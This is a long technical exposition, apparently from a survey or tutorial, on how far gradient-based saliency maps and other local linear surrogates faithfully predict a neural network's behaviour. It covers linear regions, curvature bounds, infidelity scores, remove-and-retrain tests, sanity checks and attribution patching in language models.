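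Another approach is to fix the radius r and bound the number of linear regions the ball can contain. In *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020) bound, layer by layer, how far each pre-activation can move when the input moves by at most r. If C units could cross zero, the ball contains at most 2^C regions. When C is zero, the surrogate is exact throughout the ball, and the method shows this without computing a distance for every unit.

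The experiment used zeros and fours from MNIST, shrunk to 6 by 6 pixels, with r = 0.4. As training went on, more and more images had a ball with only one region, so the region boundaries seemed to move away from the data. Yet balls around training images tended to contain more regions than balls around arbitrary points. This second finding is weaker than it looks, because 2^C is an upper bound and may be looser for some inputs than for others. Hanin and Rolnick saw boundaries move away early in training and then come back, so training may not have one steady effect.

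All these networks are tiny by current standards. If the distance continued to shrink as 1/N, a network with a million ReLUs would have a radius of about a millionth, but that is an extrapolation from small fully connected networks. Networks with smooth activations, such as the vision transformers that Myana and colleagues tested, have no linear regions, so this distance is not defined for them.

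### Beyond the edge

A surrogate with an exact radius of 0.0006 may still be useful at a distance of 0.001. A ReLU network has no jumps, so the error is zero at the edge and grows gradually beyond it. In the two-ReLU example, the error is only 0.2 at (1.6, 1), which is 0.1 past the edge.

Further out, the surrogate's error depends on how the switches combine. Each switch changes the gradient by a fixed vector, the contribution of the unit that turned on or off. Suppose that 100 units switch between x and some other input, and that each changes the gradient by a hundredth of its length. If the changes are all perpendicular to one another, they alter the gradient by a tenth of its length in total, and the surrogate remains a good approximation. If they all point the same way, the total change is as long as the gradient itself and could cancel it completely. The number of regions in a ball is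 therefore of little use for estimating the error without the size and direction of the gradient changes between them.

The example network is an extreme case because switching one of its two units, the second ReLU, changes the derivative for x₁ from 1 to −1. In a network with thousands of units, one switch rarely changes the gradient this much, so the useful radius may be far larger than the exact one, by an amount that depends on the input.

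### A bound from curvature

Smooth activations such as the softened ReLU or GELU replace each kink with a bend, and the gradient then changes everywhere, if only slightly. A bound on the error requires a limit on how fast it changes. Let L be the largest curvature in the ball, meaning the fastest rate at which the gradient changes per unit of distance, in any direction. At x, the network and its tangent have the same slope. After a distance t, their slopes differ by at most L·t. Adding up these differences from 0 to r shows that the error within the ball is at most

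½·L·r².

The surrogate's error is therefore at most e within a radius of √(2e/L), so accepting four times the error only doubles the radius. Günther and colleagues want explanations to include a radius and a limit δ on how fast the gradient changes within it. A reader given both can replace L with δ in the bound and calculate the largest possible error within that radius.

We can check how tight the bound is by replacing both ReLUs in the example with the softened ReLU of Mehrpanah and colleagues, with sharpness β = 10. The maximum curvature is then 5, so for a tolerance of 0.1 the bound gives a radius of √(0.2/5) = 0.2. The surrogate at (1, 1) stays within 0.1 of the network out to a distance of about 0.47. The bound is conservative because it uses the maximum curvature from x outward, although the nearest bend is centred half a unit away. Using only the curvature inside the ball, which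 is lower, raises the guaranteed radius to 0.30.

The bound is least useful near sharp bends. As β grows, the softened network approaches the ReLU network, whose surrogate is exact out to 0.5. But the largest curvature grows in proportion to β, so the radius calculated from it is only 0.02 at β = 1000. For a ReLU network, software that computes second derivatives returns zero curvature, which seems to justify an infinite radius. The bound does not hold across a kink, however, so the distance formula is needed instead.

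For a large smooth network, the main obstacle is finding L, as it was for the stability theorem of Myana and colleagues. Software can estimate the curvature at one input, but the bound needs the maximum curvature over a whole ball. The one exception they mention is networks built so that their outputs can never change faster than their inputs. Even for these networks, we would need to know how fast the gradient changes as well as how fast the output does.

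### The worst direction and a random one

A bound on a ball holds in every direction, including the worst. Measurements usually start with random directions, and in high dimensions their results can differ greatly from the bound.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With that many dimensions, a random direction is almost always within one degree of perpendicular to any fixed direction. Suppose the network curves only in the direction of its gradient, and that at distance r in that direction the surrogate's error is as large as the change it predicts. At the same distance in a random direction, the predicted change is typically smaller by a factor of 388, the square root of 150,528, while the error is smaller by a factor of about 150,528. Testing random directions would therefore give a relative error of around 0.3%, even though the relative error in the gradient's direction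 is 100%.

This example is plausible. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) mentions an earlier observation that a network's loss, the quantity that training minimises, curves most along its gradient. This is also the direction in which a reader of the saliency map would expect changes to matter most.

Testing in random directions can also make the linear model look less accurate than it is. If the network curves equally in all directions, the model's error at distance r is the same in each of them, but the output changes much less in a random direction than along the gradient, so the relative error is larger.

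Lee and colleagues compared how much the gradient changes at random and worst-case points near a photograph, allowing each colour value to change by up to 8/256 of its range. They used an 18-layer residual network, which has connections that skip over layers, and 1,024 photographs from a collection with 256 categories. For the median photograph, the summed absolute change in the gradient's entries averaged 777 at random points and was 1,118 at the worst point they found, only 44% larger. But random points in this neighbourhood aren't especially close to the photograph, because changing each value by a random amount up to 8/256 moves the image by a Euclidean distance of about 9. SmoothGrad's noise shows the same effect on a larger scale.

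The true worst case may also be larger than 1,118, because Lee and colleagues searched for it with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate images and is not guaranteed to find the maximum. The usual search follows the derivative of the gradient, but in a ReLU network that derivative is zero wherever it exists. Only 42 of the 1,024 photographs received a different label at the point with the most distorted gradient, so an unchanged label is poor evidence that the map is unchanged.

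The claim that the surrogate holds "within r" includes the worst direction, so it has to be checked there. Testing random directions is enough to show that the surrogate usually holds at distance r, provided that the random changes resemble those the reader has in mind.

### Shattered gradients

In some networks, gradients at different inputs have almost nothing in common. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied this in networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They set the weights at random and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the last.

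They explain this by counting paths. The gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output that pass only through units that are on, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Suppose half of the units in every layer are on for each of two inputs, and a quarter are on for both. Then half of the units that are on for the first input are also on for the second, so over L layers the two inputs share a fraction 1/2^L of their active paths. The initial weights are random, so paths that the inputs don't share contribute unrelated amounts, and the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2^L. With 24 layers, that is about one in 17 million.

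The correlation falls more slowly in residual networks, because a path can skip layers. With batch normalisation and a factor that scales down each layer's contribution, it falls only as 1/√L. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that a residual network with 100 layers can keep a correlation of 0.7 if this factor is 0.1, but only 0.1 if the factor is 1.

If a trained network behaved like the plain 24-layer one, its surrogate would fail very close to the input, because the small changes at each switch would quickly add up to an unrelated gradient. The paper does not show that any trained network behaves this way. It analyzes networks before training, and the researchers expected shattering to decrease during training. Myana and colleagues nevertheless cite shattering as one reason why the maps of trained networks are noisy, which the proof does not establish. The assumption about shared units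 also excludes pairs of inputs that are very close together, since nearly all of their units are in the same state. The theorem therefore can't be used to find the radius within which gradients agree.

### Measuring the radius

Where calculation fails, one can compare the surrogate with the network directly. A reasonable procedure for one input x has six steps:

1. Choose the output, such as the difference between the top two logits, and the largest error to accept.
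2. Choose a grid of radii, each perhaps twice the last, that includes the sizes of change the map's readers care about.
3. At each radius, draw several hundred random directions, move x by exactly r in each, and run the network.
4. Record the difference between the network's output and the surrogate's prediction, as well as the actual change in the output.
5. At each radius, search for the input in the ball where the error is largest.
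6. Report the largest radius at which the error stays within tolerance, separately for random directions and for the worst one found.

Absolute error is misleading close to x, where the output hardly changes and even a blank map, which predicts no change, has a tiny error. Dividing the error by the actual change in the output corrects for this, giving a blank map a relative error of 100% at every radius. It is best to divide the average error by the average change, because the actual change is close to zero in some directions and the individual ratios there become huge.

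The table shows the results of applying the procedure to the two-ReLU example at (1, 1). The typical values are root mean squares over all directions, and the last column is the typical error divided by the typical change.

| Radius | Worst error | Typical error | Typical change in score | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 11% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 56% |
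| 2 | 3.00 | 1.61 | 1.27 | 127% |

A user who accepts a relative error of 10% can use the surrogate out to a radius of almost 0.6, slightly beyond the radius within which it is exact. At a radius of 2, the surrogate does worse than a blank map. At every radius beyond 0.5, the error is largest when only x₁ increases, because that turns on the second ReLU.

The search for the worst case resembles the local linearity measure of Qin and colleagues. For a loss ℓ and a change δ to the input, they define

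γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|,

where the maximum is over all changes that alter no feature by more than ε. This is the largest error of the tangent to the loss. They estimate it by taking 50 steps in whichever direction increases the error, returning to the permitted range after any step that leaves it. To adapt the measure to a saliency map, replace the loss with the output that the map explains, and the limit on each feature with an L2 ball.

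Each step of this search needs only first derivatives, because the error increases fastest in the direction ∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x), the difference between two gradients. It therefore works on ReLU networks, unlike a search for the largest change in the gradient. The gradient difference is zero at x and, in a ReLU network, throughout the linear region around x, so a search that starts there never moves. Starting from several random points on the edge of the ball avoids this. The result is only a lower bound on the largest error in the ball, because a longer search might find a larger error.

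Qin and colleagues applied their measure to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255. They compared networks that had the same architecture but were trained against attacks of different strengths. γ was around 10 for networks trained against attacks of one or two steps, and around 0.1 for those trained against attacks of four or more. The loss is minus the log-probability of the correct class, so an error of 10 means that the tangent gets that probability wrong by a factor of about 22,000, while an error of 0.1 means a factor of 1.1. At the same radius, the tangent was therefore a good model of some of these networks and a very inaccurate model of others.

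The measure also bounds how much the output can change. For any permitted change δ, the output changes by at most |δ·∇f(x)| + γ, and on an L2 ball the first term is at most r·‖∇f(x)‖. If the difference between the top two logits exceeds r·‖∇f(x)‖ + γ, the runner-up cannot overtake the top class anywhere in the ball. In the example at (1, 1), with r = 0.3, the sum is 0.42 and the score is 0.5 above the threshold, so the label can't change. When γ comes from a search, this result is evidence that the label can't change, but doesn't prove it.

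The radius has to be measured at the input that the map explains, because a radius that is safe on average can be much too large for a particular photograph. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports a local linearity error on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using random changes of up to 4/255 per colour value. Networks with robust training had average errors about a hundred times smaller than an ordinary network's. For an adversarially trained network, the average error was 0.0000082, but the standard deviation was about six times as large, so a few photographs must have had errors far above the average.

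### A radius that is too small or too large

LIME can fail to give a useful explanation if the radius is too small. In Gaudel and colleagues' experiment with a random forest that classified wines, LIME's default width of 0.75 gave a usable set of coefficients. At a width of 0.1, all the coefficients were zero, and at 100, their order of importance changed. A reader who saw only one of these explanations could not tell that it depended on the width.

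A very small width reduced the surrogate to a constant, as in the analysis by Garreau and von Luxburg. LIME creates its altered copies without regard to the width, so shrinking the width leaves nearly all the weight on the original input. Gaudel and colleagues varied the width and measured how well the surrogate fitted. For the two wines they plotted, R² never rose above about 0.6 and did not always improve as the width grew.

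s-LIME instead uses the width when it creates the copies. For a table, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the features. For an image, it fades each patch towards black by a random fraction of at most σ. Every copy has equal weight, and all of them move closer to the original as σ shrinks. If the model is differentiable, the coefficients then tend to its gradient instead of to zero. This removes the conflict between locality and faithfulness that the sampling caused. The conflict remains for models that are flat near the input, such as random forests, and s-LIME cannot handle text, because a word cannot be partly present.

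When the radius is too small, the measured error of a plain gradient is close to zero, but so is the change in the output, and the map is not a reliable guide to any change that a person would make. At even smaller radii, rounding makes the measurement itself unreliable. Networks often compute with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, so a change much smaller than a millionth is lost in a logit near 10. If the relative error rises again at the smallest radii on the grid, rounding is the likely cause.

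When the radius is too large, the relative error approaches or exceeds 100%. A surrogate fitted at that radius, as in s-LIME or SmoothGrad, can still have the smallest error of any linear model, but its R² may be close to zero. Its coefficients may also keep changing as the radius grows, like SmoothGrad's coefficient for x₁ in the example, because each increase brings in different parts of the network.

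Between these extremes, the right radius depends on the change the reader wants to know about. If an applicant asks what would happen after paying off 0.5 of debt, and the gradient's surrogate holds only within 0.1, a more accurate gradient would not help. A surrogate fitted at a distance of 0.5 might help, if its error at that distance is small enough. Otherwise, the lender can run the network on the changed application and report the new score.

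## Testing whether the surrogate predicts the network

A saliency map with weights w predicts that changing the input by δ will change the output by w·δ. To test this, change the input by δ, run the network and compare the actual change in output with w·δ. Measuring a radius relies on the same comparison. Averaging the comparison over many changes also gives a score for any map that keeps the signs of its weights, including one published without a radius.

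### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a score of this kind. If I is the amount subtracted from the input, the infidelity of w at x is

INFD(w) = E[(I·w − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

Here I·w is the drop in output that the map predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them, so a map that predicts every change correctly scores zero. The average is taken over a distribution of perturbations that the tester must choose.

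At (1, 1), the two-ReLU network has a score of 1 and a plain gradient of (1, 1). The test uses four equally likely perturbations, each of which raises or lowers one feature by 1. Raising x₁ means I = (−1, 0), so the gradient predicts a fall of −1, which is a rise of 1. The score at (2, 1) is still 1, so the squared error is 1. The gradient predicts the other three changes exactly, so its infidelity is 1/4. The table gives the infidelity of this and other maps for perturbations of both 1 and 0.4.

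| Map at (1, 1) | Infidelity, changes of 0.4 | Infidelity, changes of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, (1, 1) | 0 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad with σ = 0.5, (0.60, 0.92) | 0.013 | 0.13 |
| Best map for changes of 1, (0.5, 1) | 0.02 | 0.125 |
| Blank map, (0, 0) | 0.16 | 0.75 |

The plain gradient is the best map for small input changes, but for large ones SmoothGrad has about half the plain gradient's infidelity. Like the errors used to measure a radius, these scores mean little without the blank map's score for comparison.

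Yeh and colleagues derive the best map for any distribution of perturbations. They write it as a weighted average of gradients along the lines from x to the perturbed inputs, but it is the same as an ordinary least-squares fit of the actual changes to the perturbations:

w* = E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ · E[I·(f(x) − f(x − I))].

If each perturbation changes one feature and its size shrinks to zero, the optimal map w* tends to the plain gradient. If the only perturbation moves the input all the way to a baseline, any map that correctly predicts the resulting change in output is optimal. Integrated gradients meets this condition, which is called completeness.

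In tests on MNIST digits, plain gradients had an infidelity of 4.12 and SmoothGrad 1.84, while the map that minimises infidelity had 0.51. The perturbations replaced the whole digit with a noisy baseline image. A plain gradient is only meant to approximate the network near the original image, so 4.12 is not evidence that it predicts poorly there. The results also don't include a blank map, which predicts no change, so they don't show whether a gradient did better than that.

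Yeh and colleagues also compared infidelity with human judgement. They made images that were half photograph of a bird or frog and half caption, and trained one network to rely on the photograph and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people looked at saliency maps and said which half the network was using. They were right 47% of the time with plain gradients, 50% with SmoothGrad, 53% with integrated gradients and 88% with the map that minimises infidelity. The infidelity scores rank the maps in the same order, but guessing would give 50%, so only the last map clearly helped. That map also had an advantage, because the perturbations used to compute it were the two halves of the image, the same alternatives people had to choose between.

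### Choosing perturbations from the claimed region

A fair test uses perturbations from the region the map is supposed to cover. For a plain gradient with a stated radius, these are changes no longer than the radius. For SmoothGrad, they are Gaussian noise with the same σ that produced the map, and for integrated gradients, they are moves to points on the segment from the baseline to the input.

Even a fair test may use unrealistic inputs. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* that real features depend on one another, whereas Gaussian noise changes them independently. The noisy copies can therefore be unlike any real data, and networks often behave erratically on such inputs. A surrogate that fits this erratic behaviour well may fit realistic inputs worse. Li and colleagues offer this as an exploratory argument, with a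 toy example.

Their alternative, mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, keeps the noise but tests predictions only at real inputs. For each real input x, it draws nearby points x′, builds the surrogate g at each x′, and averages

(f(x) − g_{x′}(x))².

This test rates an explanation method across a dataset, not the map of one applicant, because its surrogates are built for artificial inputs. *Locally Invariant Explanations*, by Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, builds and tests surrogates on real inputs. Its "generalized infidelity" is the average absolute error when the surrogate of one test example predicts the network's output at a neighbouring test example.

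Infidelity can also refer to a much weaker measure, the surrogate's error at the input it explains. Any linear model with the right intercept scores zero on this measure, whatever its weights. A published infidelity score is therefore hard to interpret without its definition.

Lenders may have many similar applicants to compare, but the nearest real photograph to a given one is usually much too far away for the gradient's linear approximation to be accurate. When no real neighbour is close enough, it is better to test the surrogate on changes that the reader has in mind, such as repaying a debt or slightly changing the lighting.

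### The no free lunch theorem

In the table above, no map has the lowest infidelity for both sizes of change. Han and colleagues prove a related general result, which they call a no free lunch theorem. Each simple model has a largest error over the whole input space. Let d be the smallest of these largest errors. If a surrogate g has an error of at most ε everywhere on one neighbourhood of x, there is another neighbourhood of x on which its largest error is at least d.

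The proof is short:

1. Find the input anywhere in the input space where g has its largest error.
2. Take as the second neighbourhood the straight line from x to that input.
3. The largest error on this line is the largest error that g has anywhere. No simple model's largest error is below d, so this one is at least d.

The proof never uses ε or the first neighbourhood. It shows that a linear model cannot match a non-linear network everywhere, and then takes a neighbourhood large enough to include a point where the two differ. That point may be very far from x and may not be a meaningful input.

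For example, fix x₂ at 1 in the two-ReLU network and let x₁ run from 0 to 2. The score rises from 0 to 1.5 and then falls to 1. The best straight line is off by at most 0.375, so d = 0.375. The tangent at x₁ = 1 has its largest error, 1, at x₁ = 2, so the theorem's second neighbourhood is the segment from x₁ = 1 to x₁ = 2. The tangent's average error on that segment is 0.25, which is less than d but consistent with the theorem, because the theorem is about the largest error. The tangent is exact for changes in x₁ of up to 0.5, so these errors don't affect a reader who only wants to know about changes of that size.

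The theorem refutes the claim that one explanation of a non-linear network is best for every purpose, but it does not show that two neighbourhoods of practical interest conflict, or that a surrogate must lose accuracy on one to gain it on the other. Whether they conflict depends on the network and has to be measured.

### The experiments of Han and colleagues

Han and colleagues used two datasets. One has 2,938 records of life expectancy in 193 countries, with 20 features per record, and the other has 9,871 applications for credit secured on a home, with 24 features per application. On each dataset they trained a linear or logistic regression and three small networks, with three, five and eight hidden layers. They explained the predictions for 100 randomly chosen test points.

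One experiment tested whether the methods recover a linear model. For the linear regression on life expectancy, plain gradients and SmoothGrad returned the model's weights. LIME, integrated gradients, gradient times input, occlusion and KernelSHAP returned each weight multiplied by its input. Occlusion works by zeroing features one at a time, and KernelSHAP by zeroing them in groups. The results for logistic regression on the credit data were similar. This experiment is a useful check on the software because the right answer is known. It is weak evidence about accuracy on a non-linear network, since the gradient of a linear model is its weights by definition.

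In another experiment, integrated gradients did better than plain gradients and SmoothGrad when features were zeroed, but worse when Gaussian noise was added, a reversal described in the section on integrated gradients. The other methods that multiply by the input gave results similar to those of integrated gradients. The reversal held in both datasets, for all the models, and for both the highest- and lowest-ranked features.

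Han and colleagues present this reversal as an illustration of their theorem, but it also occurs in linear models, where the theorem does not apply because d is zero. In the model 2x₁ − 4x₂ at (3, 1), setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 6 and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 4, so x₁ ranks first. If both features receive the same amount of noise, x₂ has twice the effect of x₁, so x₂ ranks first. One surrogate, with weights (2, −4), predicts all these changes exactly. Han and colleagues included linear regression in their tests, and their networks for the credit data were barely more accurate than logistic regression (75% against 74%). Much of the reversal therefore probably comes from the difference between weights and weights times inputs, not from curvature.

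Han and colleagues rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so setting a feature to zero gave a country roughly the lowest value of that feature in the dataset. This is often a large change, and the plain gradient must be multiplied by the size of the change to predict its effect. A ranking test that skips this multiplication penalises the map for a prediction it doesn't make.

### Deleting pixels and retraining

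Researchers often test saliency maps on photographs by deleting the pixels the maps rank highest and measuring how far the network's accuracy falls. Deleting pixels changes the image a lot. If values typically differ from the average colour by 0.25, replacing a tenth of the values in a 224 by 224 colour image with that average moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 31. The result is also unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy may fall because the image is strange, whether or not the deleted pixels were important.

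Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested a ResNet-50 network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. Networks that they trained from scratch on photographs altered in this way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the original network could not use it.

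ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains five new networks from scratch, and measures their accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better map. On three large image datasets, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking, and SmoothGrad did worse than the individual maps it averages. VarGrad, the variance of the noisy gradients, did far better, as did a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging.

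This success has little to do with linear surrogates. The two best methods don't return signed weights, and VarGrad's values are largest where a linear model fits worst. A method can evidently find pixels that a new network would need without predicting how the original network responds to a change in its input.

Hooker and colleagues recognise that the retrained network is not the one the map explained, and their own artificial example shows how much this can matter. Its 16 features share a source of noise, and only four also contain a signal about the label. They fitted a linear model and deleted the 12 features without signal first, which they regard as the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining but held up with it, and they conclude that only retraining reveals that the ranking is bad. But the original least-squares model did depend on those 12 features. It gave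 them non-zero weights because subtracting them cancels noise in the other four. A retrained model can cancel the noise using only the remaining four, so ROAR measures which features the task needs, not which ones the model uses.

ROAR has other problems. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. For example, deleting every pixel of a dog leaves a hole in the shape of a dog. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version for a 2026 workshop, reports a persistent bias related to blurriness in ROAR and in ROAD, another removal test. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the network, so if blurring improves the score, the score does not reliably measure how much the map reveals about it.

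### Accurate surrogates that miss useful features

Many readers assume that the pixels with the largest gradients are the ones that matter for the task. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this assumption with a variant of ROAR called DiffROAR. For each image, one copy keeps only the k% of pixels with the largest gradients and another keeps only the k% with the smallest. The rest become zero. New networks learn from each set, and

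DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%.

A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the pixels with small gradients were more useful. Residual networks trained normally on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet had negative scores whenever k was below 40%. Simpler networks had positive scores on photographs of house numbers and scores close to zero on pictures of clothing. Networks trained against adversarial changes had positive scores on all four datasets. The shape of the mask could affect these results, as it does in ROAR, particularly because the mask comes from the gradient for the predicted label and may reveal that label.

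A surrogate can have no error and still fail this test. Suppose the label is the sign of x₁, which is always 1 or −1, and x₂ is zero in every example. The network's score is x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient, (1, 10), predicts the effect of every change exactly, so its infidelity is zero for any choice of perturbations. But if the two classes are equally common, a new network trained only on x₂, the feature with the larger gradient, is right half the time, while one trained only on x₁ is always right, so DiffROAR is −50 percentage points. Training would not necessarily correct the weight on x₂, because a feature that is always zero has no effect on the loss. The corner pixels of MNIST images are similar, since they are almost always black.

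Shah and colleagues found a less artificial case with their BlockMNIST dataset. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a fixed pattern that carries no information about the label. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed their predictions, yet the gradients of normally trained networks highlighted both blocks. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They call the highlighting of both blocks feature leakage, because the map for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images.

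They proved a version of this for an idealised network with one infinitely wide hidden layer. In the training data, a signal can appear in several positions, but each input has it in only one. One of the classifiers that separate the classes by the widest margin has a gradient that is equally large at all these positions and zero everywhere else. A linear model that adds up the values at these positions has the same kind of map, and its surrogate is exact.

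Leakage can therefore occur even when the local explanation is accurate. Drawing part of a digit over the meaningless pattern might well change the score, and a gradient there would correctly predict that change. But this does not show that the network used the pattern to reach its decision.

### Randomising the network

A more basic check is whether the map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

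Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed when the weights became random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, because the method multiplies by the input. The rank correlation between the signed maps from before and after randomization nevertheless fell to zero almost at once.

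Yeh and colleagues found a similar difference when they randomised only the last layer of a ResNet-50. For plain gradients, the correlation between the maps before and after randomisation was 0.17 when signs were kept and 0.57 when absolute values were used. A reader who sees only an absolute-value map could easily miss that the network's last layer has been randomised.

Passing the check shows only that the map depends on the weights or the training labels. A plain gradient with every sign reversed would pass just as well, because it would change by the same amount when the weights changed, yet it would predict a fall wherever the score rises. Any method that computes the network's true gradient will almost certainly pass, so the check is more useful for catching methods that are not surrogates than for ranking surrogates.

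Failing a sanity check is informative but not always decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the data. Its tests use images with several objects, only one of which determines the label, so a map has to change if the network relies on a different object. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed these tests.

### Matching the network without matching its accuracy

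A surrogate can match a network's outputs closely without matching its accuracy. Eshbaugh measured the match with a linearity score, the R² of the best linear fit to a network's outputs over a whole dataset. For a network that predicts medical insurance costs, the score was 0.92. The network predicted the actual costs with an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the costs and only 0.67 for the network's linear surrogate.

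The last figure warrants some caution because the surrogate may not have been the best linear fit on the data used for scoring. If both linear models were the best fits on the same data, the surrogate could score lower than the direct model only if the network's errors contained a linear pattern. A shortfall of 0.11 would then mean that a simple linear correction could raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which is unlikely.

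In Eshbaugh's experiment on Californian house prices, the network was trained on the middle 80% of the income range. Its linear surrogate matched it about equally well in that range and among the top 10% of incomes, with a linearity score of about 0.65 in both. The surrogate predicted prices worse than the network in the middle range, but better among the top incomes, where the network did badly. How well a surrogate matches a network is therefore a poor guide to which of them is more accurate.

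These surrogates are global, so the results apply only partly to saliency maps. On data generated from the curve x·sin(x) between −4 and 4, Eshbaugh's network had an R² of 0.98 and the best straight line had about −0.01. But a tangent to that curve is off by at most 0.016 within 0.1 of the point where it touches, so each tangent is an accurate local model. The straight line doesn't capture how the slope changes from one input to the next, and no single saliency map contains that information either.

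## Gradients in language models: word inputs and internal activations

A language model, which predicts how a text continues, splits its input into tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. It looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding, and computes its logits from these vectors. Software can differentiate the logits with respect to the embeddings, so a sentence has a plain gradient just as an image does. However, a sentence can only change by whole tokens, while a photograph can change by a single grey level, so almost no points in a small ball around the sentence's embeddings correspond to actual text.

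Replacing one token with another is a large step in embedding space unless their embeddings are nearly parallel. If two embeddings have equal length, the distance between them is 1.41 times that length when they are perpendicular and equal to that length when they are 60 degrees apart. It falls below a tenth of the length only when the angle is less than about 6 degrees.

Suppose three words have the embeddings (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 0) in the two-ReLU network, and the text consists of the first word. As before, the surrogate at (1, 1) wrongly predicts a rise of 1 at the second word, but it correctly predicts a fall of 1 at the third. Both words are at a distance of 1, outside the radius of 0.5 within which the surrogate is exact, so the radius alone isn't enough to tell which prediction to trust.

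A map for text usually gives each word one number, although the gradient for a word is a vector. The length of that vector shows how sensitive the score is in the direction that changes it fastest, which may not lead to any word. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between two embeddings predicts the effect of replacing one word with the other. Averaging gradients over noise or along a path doesn't avoid the problem of distance, because the points being averaged over aren't text. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that two inputs can be blended only as embeddings, not as strings of words.

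### Patching an internal activation

Much recent work on language models applies the same linear estimate to activations inside the network. An activation is the output of an internal component for a given input. The component may be a single neuron or an attention head, which moves information from some words to others. Researchers can measure a component's effect with activation patching. They run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as one that asks for Barcelona's country and one that asks for Beijing's. They copy the component's activation from the Beijing run into the Barcelona run, recompute the later layers, and record how much the score for "Spain" changes.

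Each component needs its own forward pass, which is slow for a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, replaces the interventions with a tangent. If a is the activation in the first run, a′ is the activation in the second and M is the score, then

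exact effect = M(a′) − M(a),

estimated effect = ∇M(a)·(a′ − a).

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every component at once. The formula is the same linear surrogate that a plain gradient gives, with an activation in place of the input. Its neighbourhood is a single point, a′, and the method does not ensure that a′ is close to a.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

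An attention head gives each word a score and uses softmax to turn the scores into weights. With two words, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the first word's score minus the second's. Suppose the output is twice this weight. In the first run s is 6, so the weight is 0.998 and the output is 1.995. In the second run s is 0, so the weight is 0.5 and the output is 1. Patching the second run's s into the first run lowers the output by 0.995.

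At s = 6 the softmax is saturated, so the output's derivative is only 0.0049. Multiplying by the change of −6 gives an estimated effect of −0.03, which is too small by a factor of 34. Patching in the opposite direction starts from s = 0, where the derivative is 0.5. The estimate is then 3, about three times the true rise. This would take the output to 4, although the output cannot exceed 2.

Kramár and colleagues found many such underestimates among queries and keys, the vectors whose products are the attention scores. Their fix recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. In the example, this gives 2 × (0.5 − 0.998), the exact effect. The surrogate is now linear in the attention weights instead of the scores. Applying the fix to all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

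They also found that attribution patching can miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Their fix, GradDrop, computes a separate estimate for each layer while blocking gradients through that layer, then averages the absolute values. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.00, which keeps the average from being negligible. The average is useful for finding components to check, but it has no sign and doesn't estimate the total effect, so it isn't a coefficient of a linear model.

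They tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The prompts included the country question, sentences in which the model must identify who received something, and random text. For each method, they ran exact patching on components in order of estimated effect, largest first, and counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching needed far fewer passes than patching in random order or patching components in groups, and the repairs reduced the number of important components it missed.

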